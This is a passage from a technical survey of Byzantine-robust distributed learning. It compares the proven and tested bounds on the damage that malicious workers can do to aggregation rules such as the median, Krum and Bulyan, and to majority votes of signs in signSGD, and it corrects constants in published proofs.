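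For the values 1 to 5, the median's ratio is at most 1/2. But $\kappa$ must also cover the worst honest values. Suppose the honest workers send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and both attackers send 1. The median is 1 and the honest mean is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.36. The honest variance is 0.24, so the ratio is 1.5. The server cannot tell the attackers from the two honest workers who also sent 1.

No other values give the median a higher ratio with seven workers and two attackers. Suppose the attackers move the median to a distance $\delta$ above the honest mean. At least two honest values must then lie at least $\delta$ above the mean, and they contribute at least $2\delta^2$ to the sum of squared deviations. The other three must lie a combined $2\delta$ or more below the mean, which adds at least $3 \times (2\delta/3)^2 = 4\delta^2/3$. The variance is therefore at least $(2 + 4/3)\,\delta^2/5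 = 2\delta^2/3$, and the ratio is at most 3/2. The same argument works for attacks in the other direction. Allouah and colleagues prove that a bound for single coordinates carries over to whole vectors if the rule treats each coordinate separately, so 3/2 is also the highest ratio for the coordinate-wise median.

Every rule has some weakness of this kind. Allouah and colleagues show that $\kappa$ can't be smaller than $B/(Q - 2B)$, which is 2/3 in this example. To see why, suppose the server receives five 0s and two 1s. If the attackers sent the two 1s, all the honest workers agree on 0, and a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must output 0. But the attackers might instead have sent two of the 0s. The server receives the same messages in both situations, as in the case of the three generals, so the rule still outputs 0. The honest mean is now 0.4 and the variance 0.24, so the ratio is 0.16/0.24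 = 2/3.

### Lower and upper bounds on the worst damage

The two sets of honest values illustrate a general point about evidence. Every attack that someone tries gives a lower bound on the worst damage, because the strongest attack does at least as much. Only a proof that covers all strategies gives an upper bound:

$$D(s_{\text{tested}}) \;\le\; \sup_{s \in \Sigma} D(s) \;\le\; \text{proved bound}.$$

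Someone who tried only the values 1 to 5 would have measured a ratio of 0.5 and might have thought the median three times as robust as it is.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, build this distinction into their definition of a rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$, which is the supremum of $D_{\text{dist}}$ over all vectors and all choices of the honest group. Any single example gives a lower bound on $\kappa^*$, and any $\kappa$ that satisfies the earlier definition is an upper bound. They also prove the first upper bound for MultiKrum, which averages several of the vectors with the best Krum scores. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum.

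The table applies the published formulas to seven workers, two of them Byzantine. The values for the median come from the argument above.

| Aggregation rule | Lower bound on $\kappa^*$ | Upper bound on $\kappa^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unlimited | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the two highest and two lowest values per coordinate) | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Krum | 1.5 | 9.71 |
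| MultiKrum (averages the five best vectors) | 2.67 | 7.13 |

The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds don't settle which is more robust in this case. Allouah and colleagues described their analysis as tight, but Bareilles and colleagues show that some of its bounds are loose. For Krum, they lower the upper bound only slightly, from 10 to 9.71, but more than double the lower bound, from 0.67 to 1.5. Allouah and colleagues ignored numerical constants in their comparison, so calling their bounds loose overstates the disagreement between the two papers.

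Researchers can also use optimisation to search for strong attacks. Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, look for malicious updates that push the server's result as far as possible in a harmful direction despite its defences. Both papers consider attackers with and without knowledge of the honest updates, and report large losses of accuracy under aggregation rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean.

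A search of this kind usually gives a higher lower bound on the worst-case damage than a fixed attack does, but it doesn't give an upper bound. The search may miss the best solution, and even the best solution maximises only the quantity that the researchers chose, typically the deviation in one round. Another strategy may do more harm over a whole run.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers have full knowledge and can collaborate. They prove a resilience theorem for their method and test the method against five attacks.

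### Damage that builds up over many rounds

Direction and distance describe a single round, but a designer cares about the model at the end of training. Allouah and colleagues connect the two. Suppose each worker computes an exact gradient on its own stored data, and let $G^2$ limit the variance between the honest workers' gradients. After $T$ rounds with a $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule and a suitable step size, the server can pick out parameters at which the gradient of the honest workers' average loss satisfies

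$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4K(L_0 - L_{\min})}{T}.$$

Here $K$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $L_0$ is the loss at the start and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears as training goes on, but the first remains. If all honest workers hold the same data, $G$ and the remaining damage are both zero.

That reassuring case depends on exact gradients. When workers estimate gradients from random samples, they disagree in every round even if their data come from the same source. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show how attackers can benefit from this noise. Their damage function is the excess loss after $T$ rounds:

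$$D_{\text{loss}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_s[L(x_T)] - L(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the best set of parameters. The attackers in their model can see the honest workers' computations, and the set of Byzantine workers never changes. By spreading the attack over time, they can send messages that look unremarkable in each round but always err in the same direction. The honest errors mostly cancel over many rounds, whereas the attackers' errors accumulate. Inner-product manipulation and an attack called "A Little Is Enough" both work in this way.

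The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method whose result stays the same when the workers swap identities within any round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and any other rule that uses only the current round's messages. For each such method there is a bowl-shaped loss function, with curvature at least $\mu$, on which attackers can keep the excess loss at or above a constant multiple of

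$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attacker fraction and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the honest gradients. More rounds of training don't remove this error, provided there are enough workers. The flatter the bowl, the larger the error.

To escape the lower bound, a method has to remember who sent what. Karimireddy and colleagues let the workers do this through momentum. In each round an honest worker sends a running average of its gradients,

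$$m_t = (1 - b)\,g_t + b\,m_{t-1},$$

where $b$ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose the honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attackers shift their messages by 0.5, which is easy to hide. With $b = 0.99$, and while the true gradient stays roughly constant, the standard deviation of the honest messages falls to about 0.07. A shift of 0.5 is now about seven standard deviations and stands out clearly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared gradient goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

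The proof requires a fixed set of Byzantine workers. If different workers could be Byzantine in each round, workers' identities would carry no information, and the lower bound would apply to every algorithm.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centered clipping, a rule that limits how far any message can pull the result away from the previous round's aggregate. In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers. But those tests used 5 or 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, while their theorem for centered clipping covers at most 10% of workers. Even within that limit, the theorem's bound on the squared error in a round can reach 4,000 times the attacker fraction times the honest spread. The tests therefore gave only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the theorem gave no upper bound for the attacker fractions tested. *Byzantines can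 also Learn from History* (2022) later redesigned the same two known attacks to exploit weaknesses in centered clipping, using the momentum that the server broadcasts, and reported that the redesigned attacks got past the defense.

### Reaching a poor minimum

The loss function of a neural network has many minima, some much better than others. A method can pass all the tests so far, in the sense that training converges, and still produce a useless model. For El Mhamdi and colleagues, the relevant damage is the gap in quality between the model that training reaches under attack and the one it would have reached without attackers:

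$$D_{\min}(s) = L(x_\infty^{s}) - L(x_\infty^{\text{honest}}).$$

In their experiments, they compare accuracy instead of loss. Their attacker is omniscient but, as they put it, not omnipotent. It knows the code and data of the server and every worker and can read every message, but it can only act by submitting gradients through the workers it controls. It can't impersonate honest workers, delay messages or alter the system's state.

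The weakness they found comes from the number of parameters. Rules such as Krum compare vectors by distance, which doesn't distinguish a small difference in every coordinate from a large difference in one. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. A Byzantine vector at the same distance from an honest one could differ from it by 10 in a single coordinate, a thousand times the typical difference. In general, this leeway grows as the square root of the number of parameters.

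Blanchard and colleagues' direction condition allows an average aggregate that is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. For example, if the true gradient is (1, 0), an average aggregate of (1, 100) has $D_{\text{dir}} = 0$. The condition on moments limits the length of such vectors, but only up to unspecified constants. Training can therefore make steady progress on average while the attacker pushes the parameters into a region that honest training would rarely reach.

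El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The resulting models ranged from mediocre to completely ineffective, depending on the step size. They add that the attacker could mount the attack without reading the honest messages, because it could estimate their average from its own data.

In their defence, Bulyan, the server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $Q - 2B$ vectors, then averages the selected values closest to the median in each coordinate. An attacker can no longer hide a large error in one coordinate, because honest values lie on both sides of the median or equal it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the attacker's leeway in each coordinate shrinks to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. However, the method needs $Q \ge 4B + 3$, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine. The theorem doesn't bound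 the quality of the final model, so it doesn't give an upper bound on $D_{\min}$.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues go part of the way towards such a bound. Their method avoids saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, and it reaches an approximate local minimum even under attack. They don't show that the minimum is a good one.

### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

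Critics can object that the worst case rarely occurs. The median reached a ratio of 1.5 only when the honest workers split three to two between exactly two values. Protecting against such cases can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Even with no Byzantine workers, Krum and two kinds of median learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy, because they treated the gradients from rarer digits as outliers.

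Defenders of the worst-case approach can answer that this is a fault of particular rules and a suitable damage function exposes it. With seven workers and no attackers, the median's $D_{\text{dist}}$ can still reach 0.75, for instance if three workers send 0 and four send 1. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore require the error to shrink to zero as the fraction of attackers does. In the same experiment, the trimmed mean and centered clipping didn't have this problem. Allouah and colleagues repair the other rules by replacing each vector with the average of its $Q - B$ nearest neighbours before aggregation, which reduces $\kappa$ to the order of $B/Q$, the best possible.

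A second criticism comes from researchers who also assume the strongest attacker. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues call existing guarantees for workers with different data "extremely conservative" and say that experiments often contradict them. They trace the problem to the assumption about honest workers, and leave the attacker as strong as before. Earlier theorems required a single limit $G^2$ on the variance between honest gradients at all parameter values, which even simple problems violate. For example, if there is one parameter $\theta$ and two honest workers have the gradients $\theta$ and 0, the variance between them is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit.

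The 2023 paper lets the limit grow with the true gradient:

$$\text{variance between honest gradients} \;\le\; G^2 + \lambda^2 \|\nabla L\|^2.$$

In the two-worker example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee once the attacker fraction reaches $1/(2 + \lambda^2)$. Below that point, the unavoidable error is proportional to

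$$\frac{B}{Q - (2 + \lambda^2)B}\,G^2,$$

and they prove an upper bound for a version of gradient descent that matches this up to a constant. The new assumption covers tasks about which the old theory could guarantee nothing. One was a regression problem with seven honest workers and three Byzantine ones, where training had coped well with four known attacks.

Under the more realistic assumption, attackers need only a third of the workers, not half, to defeat every algorithm if $\lambda = 1$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues tested four aggregation rules on MNIST, giving each honest worker images of only one digit. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, so the older theory was too optimistic about how many attackers could be tolerated.

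## The strongest attack on a majority vote of signs

An attacker who votes against the true gradient's sign on every coordinate in every round does the most damage possible to a majority vote of signs, if damage means the chance of a wrong aggregation. Mengoli and colleagues base their guarantee for signSGD on this fact.

### One vote per coordinate

An attacker that multiplies its gradient estimate by a million still sends the same signs, and the server sees nothing else. The server also counts each coordinate separately. So on any one coordinate, the $B$ attackers decide only how many of them vote correctly. Call this number $A$, and let $Z$ be the number of honest workers who vote correctly. If a tie counts as a failure, the aggregation is wrong when

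$$Z + A \le \frac{Q}{2}.$$

A larger $A$ can only make this harder to satisfy. If some plan with $A > 0$ produces a wrong aggregation for a particular set of honest votes, then $A = 0$ produces one for the same votes. Therefore

$$\Pr\!\left[Z + A \le \tfrac{Q}{2}\right] \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[Z \le \tfrac{Q}{2}\right],$$

and the attackers reach the right-hand side by always voting wrong. The inequality holds even if they choose $A$ after reading the honest votes, or by tossing coins.

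For this attack, the attackers need only one bit per coordinate, the true sign. Once each of them has it, they don't need to communicate. They also gain nothing by reading the honest votes, because their best vote is the same whatever those votes are. In the bit game, by contrast, seeing the honest message first doubled the attacker's chance of success. Mengoli and colleagues' Definition 2.1 gives the attackers much more than this attack needs. Each attacker's flip probability is $q = 1$.

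In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) described attackers who all send the opposite of the true sign as the worst case for the server's estimate. Akoun and Meyer used the same worst case in their 2022 proof. Mengoli and colleagues (2025) add an explicit definition of omniscience and of the strongest damage, but they cite neither earlier paper.

### How many attackers the vote tolerates

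Each honest worker votes correctly with probability $p$, so on average $Mp$ honest votes are correct. If every attacker votes wrong, these are the only correct votes, and they must make up more than half of the total:

$$Mp > \frac{Q}{2}.$$

Substituting $M = (1-\alpha)Q$ gives the limit on the attacker fraction, and substituting $Q = M + B$ gives the same limit as a number of attackers:

$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p} \qquad \Longleftrightarrow \qquad B < (2p-1)M.$$

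If 100 honest workers are each right 60% of the time, they cast about 60 correct votes and 40 wrong ones. Twenty attackers voting for the wrong sign erase that 20-vote lead.

| Sign accuracy $p$ | Limit on $\alpha$ | Limit on attackers per 100 honest workers | $S$ that guarantees $p$ | $S$ needed with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/6 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
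| 0.9 | 4/9 | 80 | 1.49 | 1.28 |

The fourth column uses the sign-error bound for single-peaked symmetric noise.

A majority vote could tolerate a share of attackers up to one half only if every honest worker were perfectly accurate. Bernstein and colleagues proved a limit of one half, but for blind attackers. A blind attacker's own estimate is noisy, so reversing it sometimes produces a correct vote by accident. $B$ such attackers therefore reduce the honest lead by only $(2p-1)B$ votes on average, and they can't erase it unless they outnumber the honest workers. Bernstein and colleagues warned that attackers who weren't blind could cooperate to control the vote.

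Akoun and Meyer's theorem gives the limit $1 - 1/(2p)$. Sohn and colleagues give it in a slightly different form. With many workers, their condition becomes $1 - \alpha > 1/(2u)$, where $u$ is a lower bound on the probability that an honest message is correct.

The limit is based on the average number of correct votes. If $\alpha$ and $p$ stay fixed while the number of workers grows, the chance of a wrong aggregation goes to zero below the limit and to one above it. With few workers, the change is gradual. For example, if nine of 27 workers are attackers, at least 14 of the other 18 must vote correctly. They fall short 2.8% of the time if $p = 0.9$, and 48% of the time if $p = 0.75$, which puts nine attackers exactly at the limit.

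The limit also applies to the workers who vote in a given round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) discusses federated learning in which the server samples only some clients each round. Suppose it draws five from a pool of 100 that contains 40 attackers. Attackers then form a majority of the sample in about 31% of rounds, and in those rounds no aggregation rule based only on the five messages can reliably distinguish attackers from honest clients.

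Mengoli and colleagues describe signSGD's fault tolerance as coming "(almost) for free" with its compression. However, honest workers' sign errors reduce that tolerance because attackers can add those wrong votes to their own. Compression can weaken other robust methods too. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that naively combining compression with robust aggregation can severely reduce resilience.

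### From the vote count to a convergence rate

Theorem 3.5 of Mengoli and colleagues concerns the vote in one round, and Theorem 3.7 turns it into a rate of convergence. The argument begins with an exact count. If the honest workers err independently and all have the same accuracy, $Z$ follows a binomial distribution, and the strongest attack succeeds with probability

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] = \sum_{k \le Q/2} \binom{M}{k} p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

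This sum is awkward to use in a proof. Cantelli's inequality replaces it with a simpler expression. It limits the chance that a random quantity falls a distance $t$ or more below its mean to $v/(v + t^2)$, where $v$ is the variance. Here the mean is $Mp$, the variance is $Mp(1-p)$ and the distance is $Mp - Q/2$, which is positive when $\alpha$ is below the limit. Since $1/(1+y^2) \le 1/(2y)$ for positive $y$,

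$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \frac{(Mp - Q/2)^2}{Mp(1-p)}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,p(1-p)}}{2\left[(1-\alpha)p - \frac{1}{2}\right]\sqrt{Q}}.$$

Both steps lose precision. For the 27 workers with nine attackers and $p = 0.9$, the exact probability is 2.8%, Cantelli's inequality gives 18% and the last expression gives 24%. But the last expression shows that the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{Q}$ as the number of workers grows.

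The next step replaces the accuracy with the signal-to-noise ratio. Mengoli and colleagues combine the two cases of the sign-error bound into a single formula,

$$1 - p \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{S}{2\sqrt{4+S^2}}, \qquad \text{which implies} \qquad \frac{p(1-p)}{\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2} \le \frac{4}{S^2}.$$

The square root of the second inequality is $\sqrt{p(1-p)} \le 2(p - \tfrac12)/S$. Substituting this into the vote bound gives

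$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \;\le\; \frac{C}{S\sqrt{Q}}, \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,(2p-1)}{2(1-\alpha)p - 1}.$$

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the last step ends with $1/(4S\sqrt{Q})$, but this recalculation, which is not in the paper, gives $1/(S\sqrt{Q})$. The difference is easiest to check without attackers, when $C = 1$. The recalculated bound is then $1/(S\sqrt{Q})$, which agrees with the bound Bernstein and colleagues derive for the same case.

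A bound of $1/(4S\sqrt{Q})$ would also be false in general. Suppose 169 honest workers have uniformly distributed noise and $S = 0.1$. Each worker is right 52.9% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 23% of the time, which is more than $1/(4 \times 0.1 \times 13) \approx 19\%$.

The rate stated in Theorem 3.7 also differs from the one derived in its proof. The stated rate appears to be correct, because the sign-error bound implies $1 - p \le 2/(9S^2)$ for every $S$, and substituting this directly into the vote bound gives the stated rate. The mistakes therefore affect constants but not the limit on $\alpha$.

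The rest of the convergence proof comes from Bernstein and colleagues. Write $L$ for the loss and $\Lambda$ for the sum over all coordinates of the constants that limit its curvature. A correct vote on coordinate $i$ lowers the loss by about $\eta|g_i|$ and a wrong one raises it by as much, so each wrong vote makes a difference of $2\eta|g_i|$. On average, one round changes the loss by at most

$$-\eta\sum_i |g_i| \;+\; 2\eta \sum_i |g_i| \Pr[\text{wrong}_i] \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Lambda.$$

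Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation for a single training example and $n$ the batch size, the number of examples each worker uses per round. Then $S_i = |g_i|\sqrt{n}/\sigma_i$, and

$$|g_i| \Pr[\text{wrong}_i] \;\le\; |g_i| \cdot \frac{C\,\sigma_i}{|g_i|\sqrt{nQ}} = \frac{C\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{nQ}}.$$

The gradient cancels. Flat coordinates have the most wrong votes, but a wrong vote there costs the least. Bernstein and colleagues set the batch size equal to the number of rounds $T$ and choose $\eta = \sqrt{(L_0 - L_{\min})/(\Lambda T)}$. Adding up all rounds, with the corrected constant, gives

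$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i |g_{t,i}|\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[\frac{3}{2}\sqrt{\Lambda (L_0 - L_{\min})} + \frac{2C}{\sqrt{Q}}\sum_i \sigma_i\right].$$

The left-hand side is the average size of the gradient during training. Halving the bound requires four times as many rounds and a batch four times as large, so each worker processes 16 times as much data. Attackers affect the bound only through $C$. With $p = 0.9$, $C$ is 1 without attackers, 3.3 if they control a third of the workers and 7.7 if they control 40%. $C$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 4/9.

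Akoun and Meyer reach a similar rate by the same route. In their version, the factor that multiplies $\sum_i\sigma_i/\sqrt{Q}$ inside the brackets is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)p - \frac{1}{2}}.$$

They say they don't need single-peaked or symmetric noise, because Chebyshev's inequality gives $1 - p \le 1/(2S^2)$. But the 2 in the denominator requires symmetry. Suppose a worker's estimate is −0.1 with probability 0.2 and 2.4 with probability 0.8. The true gradient is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the claimed bound on the probability of a wrong sign is 14%, but the worker gets the sign wrong 20% of the time. Without symmetry, Chebyshev's inequality gives $1/S^2$. The theorem still holds if 1/2 replaces $1/(2\sqrt{2})$.

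### Strongest for the vote, but not for every loss

The always-wrong attack maximises the chance of a wrong aggregation on every coordinate at once. That is the quantity in the convergence proof, but it's not the same as harm to the model. A small example, not taken from any of the papers, shows the difference. Let

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{2}x^{\top} H x, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad \eta = 0.2.$$

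The loss is 0.1 and the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), so both parameters should decrease. Suppose the attackers have enough votes to decide both coordinates.

| Wrong signs | New parameters | Change in the loss | Upper limit from the convergence proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.036 | +0.036 |
| One | (1.2, 0.8) | +0.076 | +0.076 |
| Both | (1.2, 1.2) | +0.044 | +0.116 |

Flipping one sign does more harm than flipping both. The loss is shaped like a long valley along the diagonal, where the two parameters are equal. Flipping both signs moves the model uphill along the gently sloping valley floor, while flipping only one moves it up the steep side.

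Which attack does more damage depends on the step size $\eta$. Flipping both signs raises the loss by $0.2\eta + 0.1\eta^2$ and flipping one raises it by $1.9\eta^2$, so the always-wrong attack does more damage when $\eta$ is below 1/9. With very small steps, only the slopes matter, so each additional wrong sign adds to the damage.

The convergence proof still covers the attacker that flips only one sign. Its curvature term uses the worst combination of moves, whichever signs are wrong, and its other terms grow with the probability of each wrong vote. An upper limit on those probabilities therefore limits the damage from every strategy. In the table, the proof's limit for two wrong signs is 0.116, more than the damage from any of the three outcomes.

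An attacker may also care about where training ends. Sohn and colleagues tested a "directional" attack, in which every attacker votes +1 on every coordinate to push the parameters one way. These votes help the server where the true sign is +1, so the attack causes fewer wrong aggregations than always voting for the wrong sign, but it may suit an attacker that wants a particular model. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as El Mhamdi and colleagues found, powerful attackers can steer training to a bad minimum, and they guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. Mengoli and colleagues leave open how vulnerable signSGD is when a model has very many parameters.

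### The accuracy that honest workers need

The limit $1 - 1/(2p)$ treats $p$ as a given number, but $p$ varies between coordinates and falls as the gradient shrinks. If attackers control 40% of the workers, honest workers need

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-0.4)} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The sign-error bound guarantees this only for $S$ above $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$. In the resnet18 run described earlier, every coordinate was below that value from roughly epoch 40, and Bernstein and colleagues add that nearly all were below it throughout training. For such coordinates the sign-error bound turns the limit into

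$$\alpha < \frac{S}{S + \sqrt{3}}.$$

| $S$ | Guaranteed limit on $\alpha$ | Limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 28% |
| 1 | 37% | 41% |
| 1.15 | 40% | 43% |
| 2 | 47% | 49% |

With Gaussian noise, a ratio of 0.97 is enough for an accuracy of 5/6, so a ratio below 1.15 does not necessarily let 40% of the workers win the vote. At much lower ratios, though, even a small minority can win.

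The limit can't hold on every coordinate throughout a successful run, because success means the gradient approaches zero. Suppose there are very many workers and 40% of them are attackers. A coordinate improves while its ratio is above 0.97, but the vote moves it the wrong way once the ratio falls below that. Its gradient then hovers around $0.97\,\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$. Adding workers doesn't help if the attacker fraction stays the same, because the extra honest votes come with extra attackers who exploit the same honest errors.

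This is not fatal to the theorem, since the proof can treat flat coordinates separately. Choose a ratio $S_c$ at which honest workers are comfortably more accurate than the limit requires. Above it, the earlier argument applies. Below it, even if the vote is always wrong,

$$|g_i|\Pr[\text{wrong}_i] \;\le\; |g_i| \;\le\; \frac{S_c\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $n = T$ this still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so training converges at the same speed as the number of rounds grows. But the factor $1/\sqrt{Q}$ is missing for these coordinates, and with it the benefit of adding workers. (This repair doesn't appear in Mengoli and colleagues' paper.)

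### Larger batches and shared data

Larger batches reduce the noise, which is why the theorem sets the batch size equal to the number of rounds. The ratio $S$ grows with the square root of the batch size, so a coordinate with a ratio of 0.1 at 128 images needs a batch about 133 times as large to reach 1.15. That is roughly 17,000 images per worker per round, a third of the CIFAR-10 training set.

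Bernstein and colleagues prove that, without attackers, a single honest worker converges even with a batch of one example, because signs that are right more than half the time move the parameters in the right direction on average. They hoped to extend this result to majority votes with blind attackers. It can't extend to the strongest attack in general, because honest workers whose signs are right only slightly more than half the time can't outvote a fixed fraction of attackers.

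Bernstein and colleagues see an advantage in large batches because workers need fewer rounds of communication to process the same amount of data. But they concede that workers may not be able to compute such batches quickly enough. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* calls large batches inefficient for deep learning when it discusses other robust methods that depend on them.

Sohn and colleagues raise the accuracy of each message by giving workers overlapping data. In their comparison with an election, every voter goes to several polling stations, and each station reports only the majority of its own votes. The voters correspond to portions of the data and the stations to workers. A round works like this:

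1. The designer splits the data into as many portions as there are workers and assigns each portion to several workers.
2. A worker computes one sign for each of its portions.
3. It sends the majority of those signs to the server.
4. The server takes the majority of the workers' messages.

In this model the workers are honest, and the attacker corrupts their messages on the way to the server. It can still only turn +1 into −1 or the reverse.

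Sohn and colleagues propose two ways to assign the data. The first gives each portion to each worker at random, with a probability proportional to $\sqrt{\log Q / Q}$. As the number of workers grows, each uncorrupted message becomes almost certainly correct, and the limit on $\alpha$ approaches one half. The second is a fixed assignment that makes the server's result always equal the majority of the original signs, even under attack. That majority can still be wrong because the honest gradients are noisy. The fixed assignment also requires a lot of computation. With 15 workers and three attackers, the published formula gives each worker an average of 10.2 portions.

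In practice, a little overlap helped a lot. Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while attackers reversed the signs computed by the workers they controlled, a weaker attack than reversing the true sign. The table shows how long training took to reach given test accuracies.

| Workers and attackers | Ordinary majority vote | Random assignment | Portions per worker, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
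| 5 and 1 | 85% after 191 minutes, never 89% | 85% after 119 minutes, 89% after 287 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 2 | 30% after 43 minutes, never 60% | 60% after 14 minutes, 88% after 245 | 2.5 |
| 9 and 3 | 79% after 750 minutes, never 88% | 79% after 351 minutes, 88% after 609 | 2 |

Workers with more portions also compute more, which might explain the improvement. Sohn and colleagues checked this by halving the batch for each portion. The total computation was then 1.25 or 1.5 times that of the ordinary vote, and accuracy was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher.

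Voting within a worker may not be the best use of the extra data. Suppose one portion gives the correct sign 75% of the time and the noise is Gaussian. The majority of three independent portions is correct 84% of the time, while the sign of their average gradient is correct 88% of the time. Averaging raises the limit on $\alpha$ from 41% to 43%, although this comparison ignores the overlap between workers.

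### What the experiments tested

Mengoli and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, both with 27 workers. The first used an artificial loss, $\frac{1}{2}x^{\top}x$ with 1,000 parameters, and added Gaussian noise to every gradient coordinate. The attackers knew the exact gradient and always sent the opposite of its signs, as in the theorem. The batch size was fixed at 1, fixed at 500, or set to the current round number, and larger batches helped training converge.

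The theory predicts this. If attackers control a third of the workers, the honest workers win the vote only where $S$ exceeds 0.67. On this loss, each coordinate of the gradient equals the parameter itself, so the vote starts moving a parameter the wrong way once it is within about 0.67 of the minimum with a batch of 1, or about 0.03 with a batch of 500. The artificial loss is also a favourable case for the always-wrong attack because it has no diagonal valley like the one in the two-parameter example. Every additional wrong sign in a round therefore raises the loss.

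In the second set, the workers trained a small image classifier on MNIST.

| Batch size | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | No convergence with more than 33% attackers |
| 256 | 200 | No convergence with 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | Convergence with up to 48% attackers |

In the 48% result, 13 workers are attackers and 14 are honest. Against attackers who know the true sign, all 14 honest workers must be right, because a single mistake gives the attackers a majority on that coordinate. If each honest worker is right with probability $p = 0.95$, all 14 are right only 49% of the time, and if $p = 0.99$, 87% of the time. For training to have succeeded, the honest workers must have been extremely accurate on the coordinates that mattered, or the attackers must have made mistakes.

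The attackers could make mistakes because they only estimated the true signs, but this hardly weakens them where $p$ is high. Nine attackers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on the wrong sign less than once in a thousand votes, so they are almost as dangerous as attackers who know the true signs. They make most of their mistakes on flat coordinates, where a correct vote achieves little. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of the strongest attack on steep coordinates but a lenient one elsewhere.

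High accuracy is plausible too. Each worker had about 2,200 training images, so a batch of 512 covered almost a quarter of its data. The settings also list momentum of 0.9, although the theorem assumes none. Momentum would have reduced the noise as much as a batch 19 times as large, if the workers applied it before taking signs, as in Bernstein and colleagues' algorithm, and if the gradient changed slowly.

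Mengoli and colleagues ran each MNIST setting once, so a different random seed might move the point at which training fails. Workers using batches of 512 also processed over three times as many images as those using batches of 64. However, the runs with batches of 64 had more rounds in which to learn and still failed with fewer attackers.

Akoun and Meyer also tested signSGD on MNIST. Accuracy declined once attackers made up more than 30% of the workers, but with momentum it stayed close to that of ordinary SGD even when nearly half the workers were attackers. These attackers were weaker than the ones in Akoun and Meyer's theorem because they opposed the honest majority rather than the true gradient. Suppose the true sign is +1 and six honest workers vote four to two for −1. Four attackers like those in the experiment would vote +1 and prevent a wrong step, whereas the strongest attackers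 would vote −1 and the step would be wrong.

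## The case for grading attackers by flip probability

An attacker that votes wrong every time must know the true sign of every gradient coordinate, and most faulty machines don't. A worker with a broken memory chip may send random bits, and one with a misplaced minus sign in its code reverses a noisy estimate, so both sometimes vote correctly by accident. A designer who plans only for the always-wrong attack treats such machines as omniscient and may pay for more honest workers than the job requires.

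Some researchers grade attackers by their flip probability $q$. They can still study the worst case by setting $q = 1$, and can also work out how many weaker attackers a majority vote tolerates.

The calculation is short. On a given coordinate, the $M$ honest workers give the correct sign an average lead of $(2p-1)M$ votes. An attacker votes wrong with probability $q$ and right with probability $1-q$, so it reduces that lead by $2q-1$ votes on average. The correct sign stays ahead if $B(2q-1) < (2p-1)M$. For $q$ above one half, this means

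$$\frac{B}{M} < \frac{2p-1}{2q-1}.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the limit for omniscient attackers, $B < (2p-1)M$. The table shows the limits when honest workers are right 80% of the time.

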